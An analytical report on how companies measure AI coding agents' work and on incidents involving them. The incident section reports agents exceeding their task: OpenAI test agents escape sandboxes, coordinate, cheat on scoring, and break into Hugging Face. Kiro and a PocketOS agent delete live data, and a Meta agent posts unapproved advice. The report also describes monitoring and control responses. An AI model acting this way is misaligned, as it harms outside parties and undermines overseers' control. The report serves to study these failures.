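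The better-known figure is a 76% rise in pull request frequency that Spotify reported in June. It covers work with all AI tools, and most of those pull requests came from a developer working with an agent. Spotify doesn't give the starting date for the comparison. Anthropic's *Coding is no longer the constraint* (2026), the listing for Gustavsson's talk, gives 60%. Gustavsson explained that the number kept growing while the slides were being prepared. He treats it as a rough indicator of how much the company ships. One result of the increase is that engineers now complain of too many pull requests to review. Spotify already approves some automatically when it considers them safe enough.

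Spotify also has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells Fleetshift and Honk to other companies. In October it opened a website for its internal tools, although the revenue from this business is unknown, according to 24matins' *Spotify passe du streaming à la vente de logiciels* (2026).

The number of changes was still growing by the autumn. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the rise had led the company to review its quality controls. Tyson Singer, Spotify's head of technology, described that review in September. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (2026) recounts how an automated library upgrade earlier in the year passed every check, then failed in production and affected users. This was the third failure on Spotify's list, at the scale of Fleet Management. Singer doesn't say whether an agent or a script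 wrote the upgrade.

Spotify responded with stronger safeguards, more capacity to undo changes, and a plan to schedule automated changes during the owning team's working hours. Spotify had already described the same working-hours rule for automatic merging in 2023, so either the rule had lapsed as the system grew or it had never covered this kind of change.

Singer blames the pace of change, which exposes gaps in testing and monitoring sooner, and rejects the idea that AI writes worse code. In the mobile app, small faults could build up from one release to the next while each release looked healthy. Honk's checks examine one change at a time, so they would not catch this either.

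## OpenAI and WhatsApp: how often agents finish the work employees give them

A count of merged changes, such as Spotify's 1,000 in ten days, leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI and WhatsApp have published figures that include at least some of them. OpenAI estimates how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them, and WhatsApp's engineers reported how many machine-written changes their colleagues accepted, edited or abandoned.

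Neither firm separates chat requests from other requests in its figures. OpenAI's figures cover its researchers' coding agents regardless of how people start them. WhatsApp's engineers can reach their system from a work chat app, a command line, a web page or their code review tool.

### How OpenAI scores a task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company measures whether coding agents complete the tasks researchers give them. An "agentic classifier", itself an AI agent, examines the tasks and judges whether each one succeeded. OpenAI also records whether a person intervened. It sorts the tasks by how long a person would have needed, as a rough measure of difficulty. These times are estimates, since nobody timed a person doing the same work. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and the engineers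 who maintain its infrastructure.

The September results include only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Suppose 300 of 1,000 tasks have no clear outcome and agents finish 322 of the other 700, or 46%. The rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The true rate is probably in the lower part of that range, because outcomes are easiest to determine when a test or measurement settles them, and agents tend to do well on such tasks.

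### From 23% to 46% in seven months

The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the subtitle "The jagged frontier". It used an updated method and reported how many tasks agents finished with no human intervention, which is the closest any of these companies has come to a success rate for unattended runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

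| Estimated human time | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The remaining 54% of the shorter tasks includes some that succeeded after as little as one correction from a researcher. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If agents finished 20 of every 100 such tasks alone, they would have finished more than 40 in total, including those where researchers helped.

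Agents might have finished some of these tasks without the help they received. A researcher who sees an agent making a mistake may correct it after two minutes, when the agent would have corrected itself after ten. The unaided rate therefore understates how often agents could finish tasks alone, though it fairly describes what happened.

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. The blurb for Udinmwen's *AI agents now finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks* (2026) reports the 25% as a 75% failure rate, which again counts every task that needed help as a failure.

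OpenAI's two figures fit what the other companies have found about small, well-specified jobs. A monitoring agent reads logs and reports what it finds, while serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. But the 79% may be less impressive than it looks. If 80% of training runs have no problem, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 80% of the time but useless. Before relying on a monitoring agent, a firm would need to know how many real problems it missed.

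### Researchers choose what to delegate

Researchers decide which tasks to give an agent, and they presumably pick ones they expect it to manage. OpenAI's rates therefore apply only to delegated tasks, not to all the work in its research organisation. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October, for example, agents finished 23% of all such tasks unaided. The tasks that people kept were probably harder.

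The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an Anthropic index in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, comparing them doesn't show which company's agents are better.

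OpenAI cautions that a change in the mix of tasks could also explain part of the rise. The same could be true of River's merge rate at Shopify. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If monitoring made up 10 of every 100 tasks researchers delegated in March and 40 of every 100 in October, and the rest were serving-code tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

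Better agents can also lower the overall rate, because people trust them with harder work. Suppose the success rates improved to 85% and 35%, but monitoring fell from 40 tasks in 100 to 10. The overall rate would drop from 47% to 40% even though the agents got better at both jobs. Sorting tasks by length partly solves this problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use OpenAI's Codex. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The September report found that code was the main use of agents inside OpenAI's research organisation in January, and that technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a tiny part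 of what agents produced.

Longer requests should lower the success rate, while more monitoring should raise it. OpenAI also tightened its research environments after agents compromised its infrastructure in July, which changed the agents' working conditions. Much of the rise from 23% to 46% is probably real, since models also improved quickly on outside tests in the same months. To find out how much, OpenAI could save a random sample of the March requests and rerun them with each new model.

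### When a wrong result looks right

The classifier can also label a plausible but incorrect result as correct. If an agent posts its useless fix for accented names with a confident summary, and the support employee replies "thanks" and closes the thread, the classifier could easily record a success.

If the classifier counts some failures as successes, it could overstate both the success rate and its improvement over time. Suppose agents succeed at 40 tasks in 100. The classifier correctly counts 38 of those successes but also counts 6 of the 60 failures, so the measured success rate is 44%. If later agents write more convincing summaries and the classifier counts 15 of the failures, the measured rate rises to 53%, although the agents still succeed at 40 tasks.

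OpenAI acknowledges that success measures of this kind are complex to develop and validate. It could have researchers judge a sample of tasks some weeks later, when they know whether the code kept working, and publish how often the classifier's results matched their judgments.

### Agent hours, cost and "slop"

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The August figure measures running time, so six hours that an agent spends on a useless change count in full, although Fortune (2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output for each day that people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that research output rose in proportion.

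In October, researchers averaged 5.7 agent workdays each, and more than two thirds of them typically ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak. The median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and use at the 90th percentile cost $23,000 a day. OpenAI attributes the growth partly to more expensive models and to changes in how the models and their harnesses behave, so the agents didn't necessarily do four times as much work.

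At OpenAI's list prices, which OpenAI itself doesn't pay, computing for a median researcher who worked 230 days would cost about $550,000 a year. That could be worthwhile at a leading AI laboratory. Few firms would pay that much for work such as repairing export buttons, but most of their tasks would need far less computing.

The researchers clearly value the agents. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. If six people with agents can match ten without them, each of the six does the work of about 1.7 people. That gain is large, but much smaller than 5.7 extra workdays per person would imply. The 40% figure is also only a guess, because the question was hypothetical.

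In interviews for the same report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless or low-quality output. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on the model GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

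In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that code per contributor had risen about eightfold in the November charts, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. One likely reason is that experiments need computing power, which better code doesn't supply. Researchers may also have run better experiments rather than more. Either way, the amount of code is a poor guide to how much research has sped up.

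More encouragingly, the number of new posts per day fell during 2026 in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel run by people. Fewer researchers also came to the office hours where several teams helped with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding office hours. Colleagues said agents were especially good at this sort of troubleshooting.

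People rarely keep going back to a source of help that doesn't work, so the fall is good evidence that agents solve many of these problems. It doesn't show how often the agents' answers are wrong. If employees now ask their questions in private agent sessions, colleagues no longer see the answers, which Shopify's rule about public channels is meant to prevent.

### WhatsApp's 25 months of automated changes

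WhatsApp's evidence is older but shows more clearly what happened to each code change. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that engineers at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, began at a hackathon in July 2023. Over 25 months, the system produced more than 3,000 changes that engineers accepted.

WhatsCode was first used to match written privacy requirements to the programs that check WhatsApp's code for particular violations. One team might write "do not log a pair of numbers" and another "do not log sender and receiver numbers", though the same check covers both. WhatsCode used a language model to find such equivalents and propose a match, which a person then reviewed. The share of requirements with an automatic check rose from 15% to 53%.

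In 2024 the team moved on to faults reported by linters. The software took 10 to 20 lines of code on either side of a fault, prompted the model for a corrected version, inserted it and ran the linter, the compiler and some tests. If a check failed, the model received the error and tried again, up to five times. The model never chose the next step, so this was not an agent in the usual sense. Stripe's blueprints give the model far more freedom.

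Agents arrived in the second quarter of 2025. They could plan a task in several steps, search code and documents, and respond to reviewers' comments. Use grew quickly, and about 20% of WhatsApp's engineers used WhatsCode in a given week. By September the Android app alone had received about 1,500 changes from WhatsCode. As at Spotify, most of the documented work was maintenance: 711 changes to adopt a framework and 692 to restructure or fix code, compared with 141 that assisted with a new feature.

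WhatsCode also sorted bug reports, a job that could take people one or two days. Its precision was 86%, meaning about one in seven of its positive judgements was wrong. It identified the root cause of WhatsApp outages 21% of the time. On-call engineers would still have to find the rest themselves and recognise when the system's answer was wrong.

### Acceptance from 9% to 100%

The paper reports acceptance rates for 11 kinds of lint fix from 2024. These are some of them:

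| Kind of fix | Merged | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Performance faults in Swift code | 15 | 100% |
| Memory and other faults in Objective-C code | 90 | 87% |
| Unsafe "power_shell" calls in Erlang code | 252 | 83% |
| Data-type conversions in Erlang code | 105 | 41% |
| Android "intents", which start another screen | 708 | 31% |
| Mostly inconsistent annotations in C-family code | 65 | 18% |
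| Android broadcast receivers | 4 | 9% |

The two extremes are based on very few changes. Judging by the published numbers, engineers merged roughly 1,280 of 3,500 changes across all 11 kinds, or 36%, but that average depends heavily on the Android intents.

Mao and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the intent fixes and the more successful ones to who reviewed them. A dedicated team reviewed the Objective-C and "power_shell" fixes, while the intent fixes went to code owners across the company, who often ignored them. The system eventually abandoned ignored changes and made new ones, and each abandoned attempt lowered the acceptance rate. If every intent fix had needed three attempts before anyone looked at it, the rate would have been 33% even with perfect code. The kinds of fix also differed in difficulty, so the difference in reviewers can't explain the whole gap. Still, the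 31% acceptance rate seems to depend at least as much on whether reviewers looked at the fixes as on how good the fixes were.

The 83% for "power_shell" needs adjusting in the other direction. WhatsCode generated 632 of these changes. Engineers accepted 252 as they were, edited 312 before accepting them and abandoned 68, of which 16 were duplicates. The 83% leaves out the duplicates and all the edited changes. Engineers accepted 40% of all the generated changes without edits, and 89% if edited changes are included. A company could honestly report any of these three percentages, so it is worth asking for the counts.

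### Accepted as written, or taken over

Mao and colleagues report that, across the whole project, engineers accepted the system's work with little or no change in 60% of cases ("one-click rollout"). In the other 40%, they took it over and revised it substantially ("commandeer-revise").

The paper's detailed counts are less favourable. Engineers left untouched 108 of the 290 privacy changes (37%) and 252 of the 564 accepted "power_shell" changes (45%). For 60% of the 3,000 changes to be untouched, about two thirds of the remaining changes would have to be. That is possible, especially if "little modification" includes small edits, but the paper doesn't provide the breakdown.

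An edit is also weak evidence that the model failed. Most edits to the "power_shell" changes were minor, such as a different name or cleaner formatting. The team wanted to clear thousands of unsafe calls, and fixing a change by hand was often quicker than improving the prompt and running it again. WhatsApp also encouraged reviewers to take over changes, partly so that a person would be accountable for them.

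Reviewers may also accept bad changes without editing them. Some treated WhatsCode's changes as automatic edits with no effect on the program's behaviour, despite descriptions to the contrary, and felt no responsibility for them. Mao and colleagues report equal bug rates in AI-written and human code, which is reassuring, but they don't give the numbers.

The paper concludes that the two patterns are a lasting feature of work with AI, not a stage on the way to full automation. The evidence is too old to support this. All of it predates October 2025, and Shopify's chief technology officer says the jump that made AI tools take off there came in December 2025. The acceptance rates are from 2024, for a system that wasn't an agent. For the 2025 agents, the paper counts merged changes but gives no acceptance rate. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose useful and feasible tasks, which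 may overstate how well AI would do on randomly selected ones.

OpenAI's March results come from older models, while its October results are much closer to the current state of the technology. The finding about reviewers should stay true for longer, because a better model doesn't help if its changes go to people who ignore them.

### A 27-hour horizon and a 46% success rate

Agents look much stronger in outside tests than in OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

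METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). As the engineering blog emptysqua.re explains, METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks that took from a few seconds to eight hours, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to the models and fitted a curve that predicts success from task length. A curve of this kind has the form

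p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

To compare this with OpenAI's results, suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one fifth as long as its horizon, which makes b about 0.86. An agent with a 27-hour horizon should then do far better than OpenAI's agents did:

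| Task length | Success implied by a 27-hour horizon | OpenAI's unaided rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 87% | 46% (2 to 4 hours) |
| 6 hours | 79% | 35% (4 to 8 hours) |

With the same value of b, OpenAI's October rates correspond to a horizon of 2.5 to 3 hours, about a tenth of METR's.

Part of the gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures comes from how they count successes. METR's agents work alone to the end of a task, while OpenAI's researchers can step in early, and the task then doesn't count as an unaided success. METR's figure covers the best public models in November, and OpenAI's covers whatever its researchers were using in October. METR also measured how long people took on its original tasks, whereas OpenAI estimated the time.

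Test tasks also need a complete description and an answer that a program can check, so designers remove ambiguity before the agent starts. A request at work may leave out the most important fact, as the thread about the French export did. Companies can also train models on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautioned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

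A task that takes an employee three hours may also be harder than one that takes an outsider three hours. Someone who has worked on a system for years can fix in three hours what would take a skilled newcomer a day or two, and the agent starts each task more like the newcomer. Inside a company, the agent also has to find the right documents, get access to other systems and satisfy a reviewer. The open-source maintainers in METR's earlier study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Benchmarks that simulate a whole company reproduce some of these difficulties.

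A firm can't use a time horizon to decide which jobs to hand over to an agent. A 27-hour horizon doesn't make it safe to leave an agent's work on a three-day project unchecked until the end. Even by METR's definition, an agent with that horizon fails half of 27-hour tasks.

METR's test results may be a better guide to how fast agents are improving at OpenAI than to how well they perform there. On the same curve, OpenAI's March rates correspond to a horizon of about 0.7 hours, so the implied horizon roughly quadrupled by October. METR's horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it also nearly quadruples in seven months. The match could be a coincidence, given how much delegation and OpenAI's methods may have affected the rates. If it isn't, unaided work inside OpenAI is improving about as fast as the test results and is roughly a year behind them.

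## Incidents in which agents caused harm or exceeded their task

When one of OpenAI's agents fails a task, it usually wastes a run and some of a researcher's time. Agents sometimes do much more damage. Between December 2025 and October 2026, they played a part in outages at Amazon, a data exposure at Meta, an attack by OpenAI's test models on another company, and an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems.

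The agents at Amazon and Meta were working for employees, so those cases are direct evidence about the kind of work people request in chat, although nothing in the public accounts shows that the requests came from a chat thread. OpenAI's agents were in testing, and the agents that entered Anthropic's systems belonged to outsiders. Those two cases show what agents can do and where company defences are weak, but they provide little evidence of how often an employee's request goes wrong.

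### Amazon: an agent deletes a live environment

In December 2025, some customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. The Financial Times later reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, caused the outage, which lasted 13 hours and affected parts of mainland China. According to AI Incident Database's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), which reproduces a news summary of that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but this time the agent had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

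Amazon blamed the misconfigured permissions and said AI was not the cause. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless users configure it otherwise. If so, somebody had either relaxed that setting or approved the deletion. In its statement, Amazon didn't say which, or who first noticed the fault.

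According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times about at least two outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". The second reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools, but Amazon says that no second event affected AWS.

Both sides agree that the agent had too much access. A role that couldn't delete live environments would have prevented the outage, so the failure was in the identity and permissions layer. A sandbox like Stripe's devboxes would also have prevented it. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

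### Amazon: advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. During one, shoppers couldn't check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the dispute over the cause. An early version of a document prepared for an internal meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that the reference was deleted before the meeting.

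Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By this account, the tool changed nothing itself. Amazon doesn't say which incident this was, so the six-hour failure may not have involved AI.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Amazon was talking about one week and the deleted passage covered several months. A "GenAI-assisted change" could also be one that an engineer wrote by hand after asking an AI tool for advice. Still, the deletion is a reason not to treat Amazon's single case as a full count of its AI-related incidents.

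Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of infrastructure for Amazon's retail site, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements and says it updated its internal guidance.

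The incident was partly a failure of the context layer, since an accurate wiki would have prevented the bad advice, but a large firm will always have some outdated pages. Amazon also admitted that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. A staged release would probably have contained the damage, whether the mistake came from an agent, a wiki or an engineer.

### Meta: a reply that nobody approved

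Bad advice also caused the incident at Meta in March, but there the agent went beyond its task. A software engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw the incident report, says the agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

An employee acted on the answer, and for more than two hours engineers could open large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, and began a security review. It confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. The public accounts leave out whether a person or a program noticed the exposure first, and what Meta changed after its review.

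The agent's only unauthorised act was to post a message. If it had needed the engineer's permission to post, the engineer might have caught the mistake. But an engineer who found the answer plausible would have approved it, with the same result. It would have been more dependable to check the resulting change before it took effect, with a second person or a program confirming that it gave no one new access to user data.

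This matters for chat agents such as River and Claude Tag because they post answers in the thread, where anyone can act on them before somebody has checked them. Suppose the agent tells the support employee that French exports will work if the customer's account gets administrator rights. If the employee follows the advice, the customer may be able to open other customers' records. The answer involves no code, so no test runs and nobody reviews a pull request. Most of the safeguards at Stripe and Spotify apply to code changes and would not prevent this.

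### OpenAI: test agents break into another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, to decide what safeguards they needed. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, without internet access or contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they used flaws in a shared internal service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

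OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's request. They found that 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had gone on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how answers were found, so the attack couldn't have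 improved the agents' scores.

OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it later rebuilds the shared service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents restore the message board and their internet access |
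| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

The sandbox failed to stop the agents, and automatic checks were the next defence. OpenAI had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on most of its staff's coding agents but not on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That claim was made in hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't know how significant their colleagues' observations in May had been.

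On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that supplied containers for training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, but other research continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. The monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

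These conditions were far from ordinary office work, because OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software, reduced their safeguards and given some of them far more computing power than its products allow. One agent hesitated because its task didn't cover an attack on a real company, but it continued after another agent posted "GO", which it accepted as authorisation. An agent in a Slack thread also has to decide whose messages count as permission. Cheating also spreads between agents in controlled experiments.

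### Anthropic: agents sent by outsiders

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. It was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. The agents did what their operators wanted, so they didn't exceed their task. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's coverage, gives both companies' accounts.

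According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then turned to other companies' commercial software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. The agents used flaws in that software to reach meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Anthropic's models, the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the code of Anthropic's AI systems.

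Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions, and Cathedral sells security tools. Alex Stamos, Cognition's head of security, reviewed the report for the Washington Post and concluded that the problem was serious. He said that connected outside software is a difficult risk for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

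Tighter permissions for the outside software would have limited what the agents could reach. Anthropic's separate accounts for Claude in each channel do not protect against this, because the weakness was in other products connected to the same company. The intrusion also shows a risk of moving more work into chat, since threads with an agent collect logs, decisions and documents in one searchable place, which makes them more useful to intruders as well as colleagues.

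### The agent or its permissions?

After incidents like these, people usually offer one of four explanations. Each has at least one good case behind it and leaves something out.

| Explanation | A case that supports it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | OpenAI's test agents attacked a company outside their task | Why the sandbox and monitoring didn't stop them |
| Excessive permissions | Kiro was able to delete a live environment | Why Kiro chose to delete it |
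| Missing review | A Meta employee acted on an answer that the engineer had not approved | Why the answer was wrong |
| Ordinary human error | An Amazon engineer trusted advice based on an old wiki | Why the tool didn't recognise that the page was outdated |

Amazon's argument about Kiro is that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. That is true, but it doesn't clear the agent. The expected number of harmful actions depends on several things at once:

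harmful actions = runs × chance that the agent attempts one × chance that nothing stops it

Suppose a firm's agent runs 100,000 times a month and tries to delete something important in one run out of 10,000. If its permissions and checks let through half of those ten attempts, the firm suffers five deletions a month. Halving the agent's tendency to try would prevent as many deletions as halving the share that gets through, so either change could reasonably be described as addressing the cause.

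Restricting an agent's permissions is more dependable than improving its model. A firm can make it impossible for an agent to delete a live database, but an improved model may still make bad decisions. Permissions are therefore the better place to start, even when the model made a bad decision.

eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* describes how a Claude-powered agent at PocketOS, a small company, ran into a mismatched credential during a routine task. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete live data, and the backups were lost too. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token worked on its live system. The agent later said it had guessed instead of verifying, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. Monitoring on OpenAI's 30-minute schedule could have interrupted an attack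 that lasted for days, but it would not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. Only a token with fewer rights, or a requirement for human confirmation, would have helped.

Permissions are only part of the explanation. The companies that make the models have been more willing than Amazon to blame the models themselves. OpenAI identified several patterns of misbehaviour in its agents, including persistence at tasks that seemed impossible. After incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude had been reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet. These findings carry some weight because they reflect badly on the companies' own products, whereas Amazon's explanation protects a product it sells.

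The software around a model, called its harness, can also change the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard harness and instructions could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. In the example above, a hundredfold reduction would turn ten attempts a month into one every ten months. The result comes from a single kind of test, so the reduction could be much smaller in everyday work. It still suggests that a firm that builds its own harness should test it together with the model.

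A newer model may also stay within its task better than an older one. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within what it was authorised to do. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI sells both models and ran the comparison itself. Even if the firm with ten attempts a month saw the full improvement, it would still have about five a month and would still need its permissions and checks.

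### Why nobody can compute a rate

These incidents don't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody outside the companies knows how many runs there were or how many were harmful. Stripe, for example, publishes merged changes but not the runs behind them. Firms have little reason to announce failures, and the Amazon and Meta cases became public because journalists learned of them from employees or internal documents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that evidence emerged in September that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed.

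Collections of cases also can't show on their own whether agents are behaving worse. METR adds cases to *Documented AI Agent Incidents* as it finds them, and scores each for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and how much it tried to hide this. The list includes 25 cases in which the agent did both to some degree. METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every incident on the list. A longer list next year could mean that agents behave worse, that people use them more, or that METR has become better at finding incidents.

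OpenAI has published the figures that come closest to showing how often such incidents happen. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation reached the highest level. If there were 20 million runs, that would be about one moderate alert for every 20,000. But many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the agents, and an alert doesn't mean that anything went wrong outside the conversation. The monitor will also have missed some misconduct. OpenAI says the monitor caught everything that employees reported separately, which is encouraging, but that comparison leaves out anything employees also missed.

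A firm can count its own runs and incidents, but a year without incidents would leave it uncertain about rare disasters. If serious incidents happen independently, a firm that averages three a year has a 5% chance of having none in a given year.

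## Experiments with simulated companies and teams of agents

Researchers running an experiment can give every model the same tasks under the same conditions and count every attempt, which isn't possible with company reports or lists of incidents. The experiments are somewhat less realistic, because the company, its staff and the consequences are invented.

### TheAgentCompany: 175 tasks in an invented firm

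*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a project of Carnegie Mellon University and outside collaborators, tested agents in a simulated software start-up. The firm has a chat program, shared documents, a task tracker and a code host. Language models simulate the employees, each with a name, a job and a list of responsibilities. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, personnel, administration and finance. In one, the agent fills in part of a tax form and must ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

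Each task has checkpoints worth a certain number of points, and the partial-credit score is

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 if it missed any. In one example, an agent moved a project's unfinished tasks to the next planning period and notified the people responsible. It then failed to run a script that measures test coverage, and never wrote the report it was supposed to share. It earned 4 of 8 points, for a score of 25%. Even with 7 of the 8 points it would have scored only 44%, which seems right for work that somebody else still has to finish.

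The best agent in December 2024 completed 24% of the tasks. In a revision of the paper the following year, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Agents did better at programming than at administration and finance, although most people would find programming harder. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers train and test models heavily on public code, while companies keep their spreadsheets and forms private. The researchers didn't have professionals try the same tasks, so the paper doesn't show how far these scores fall below a human employee's.

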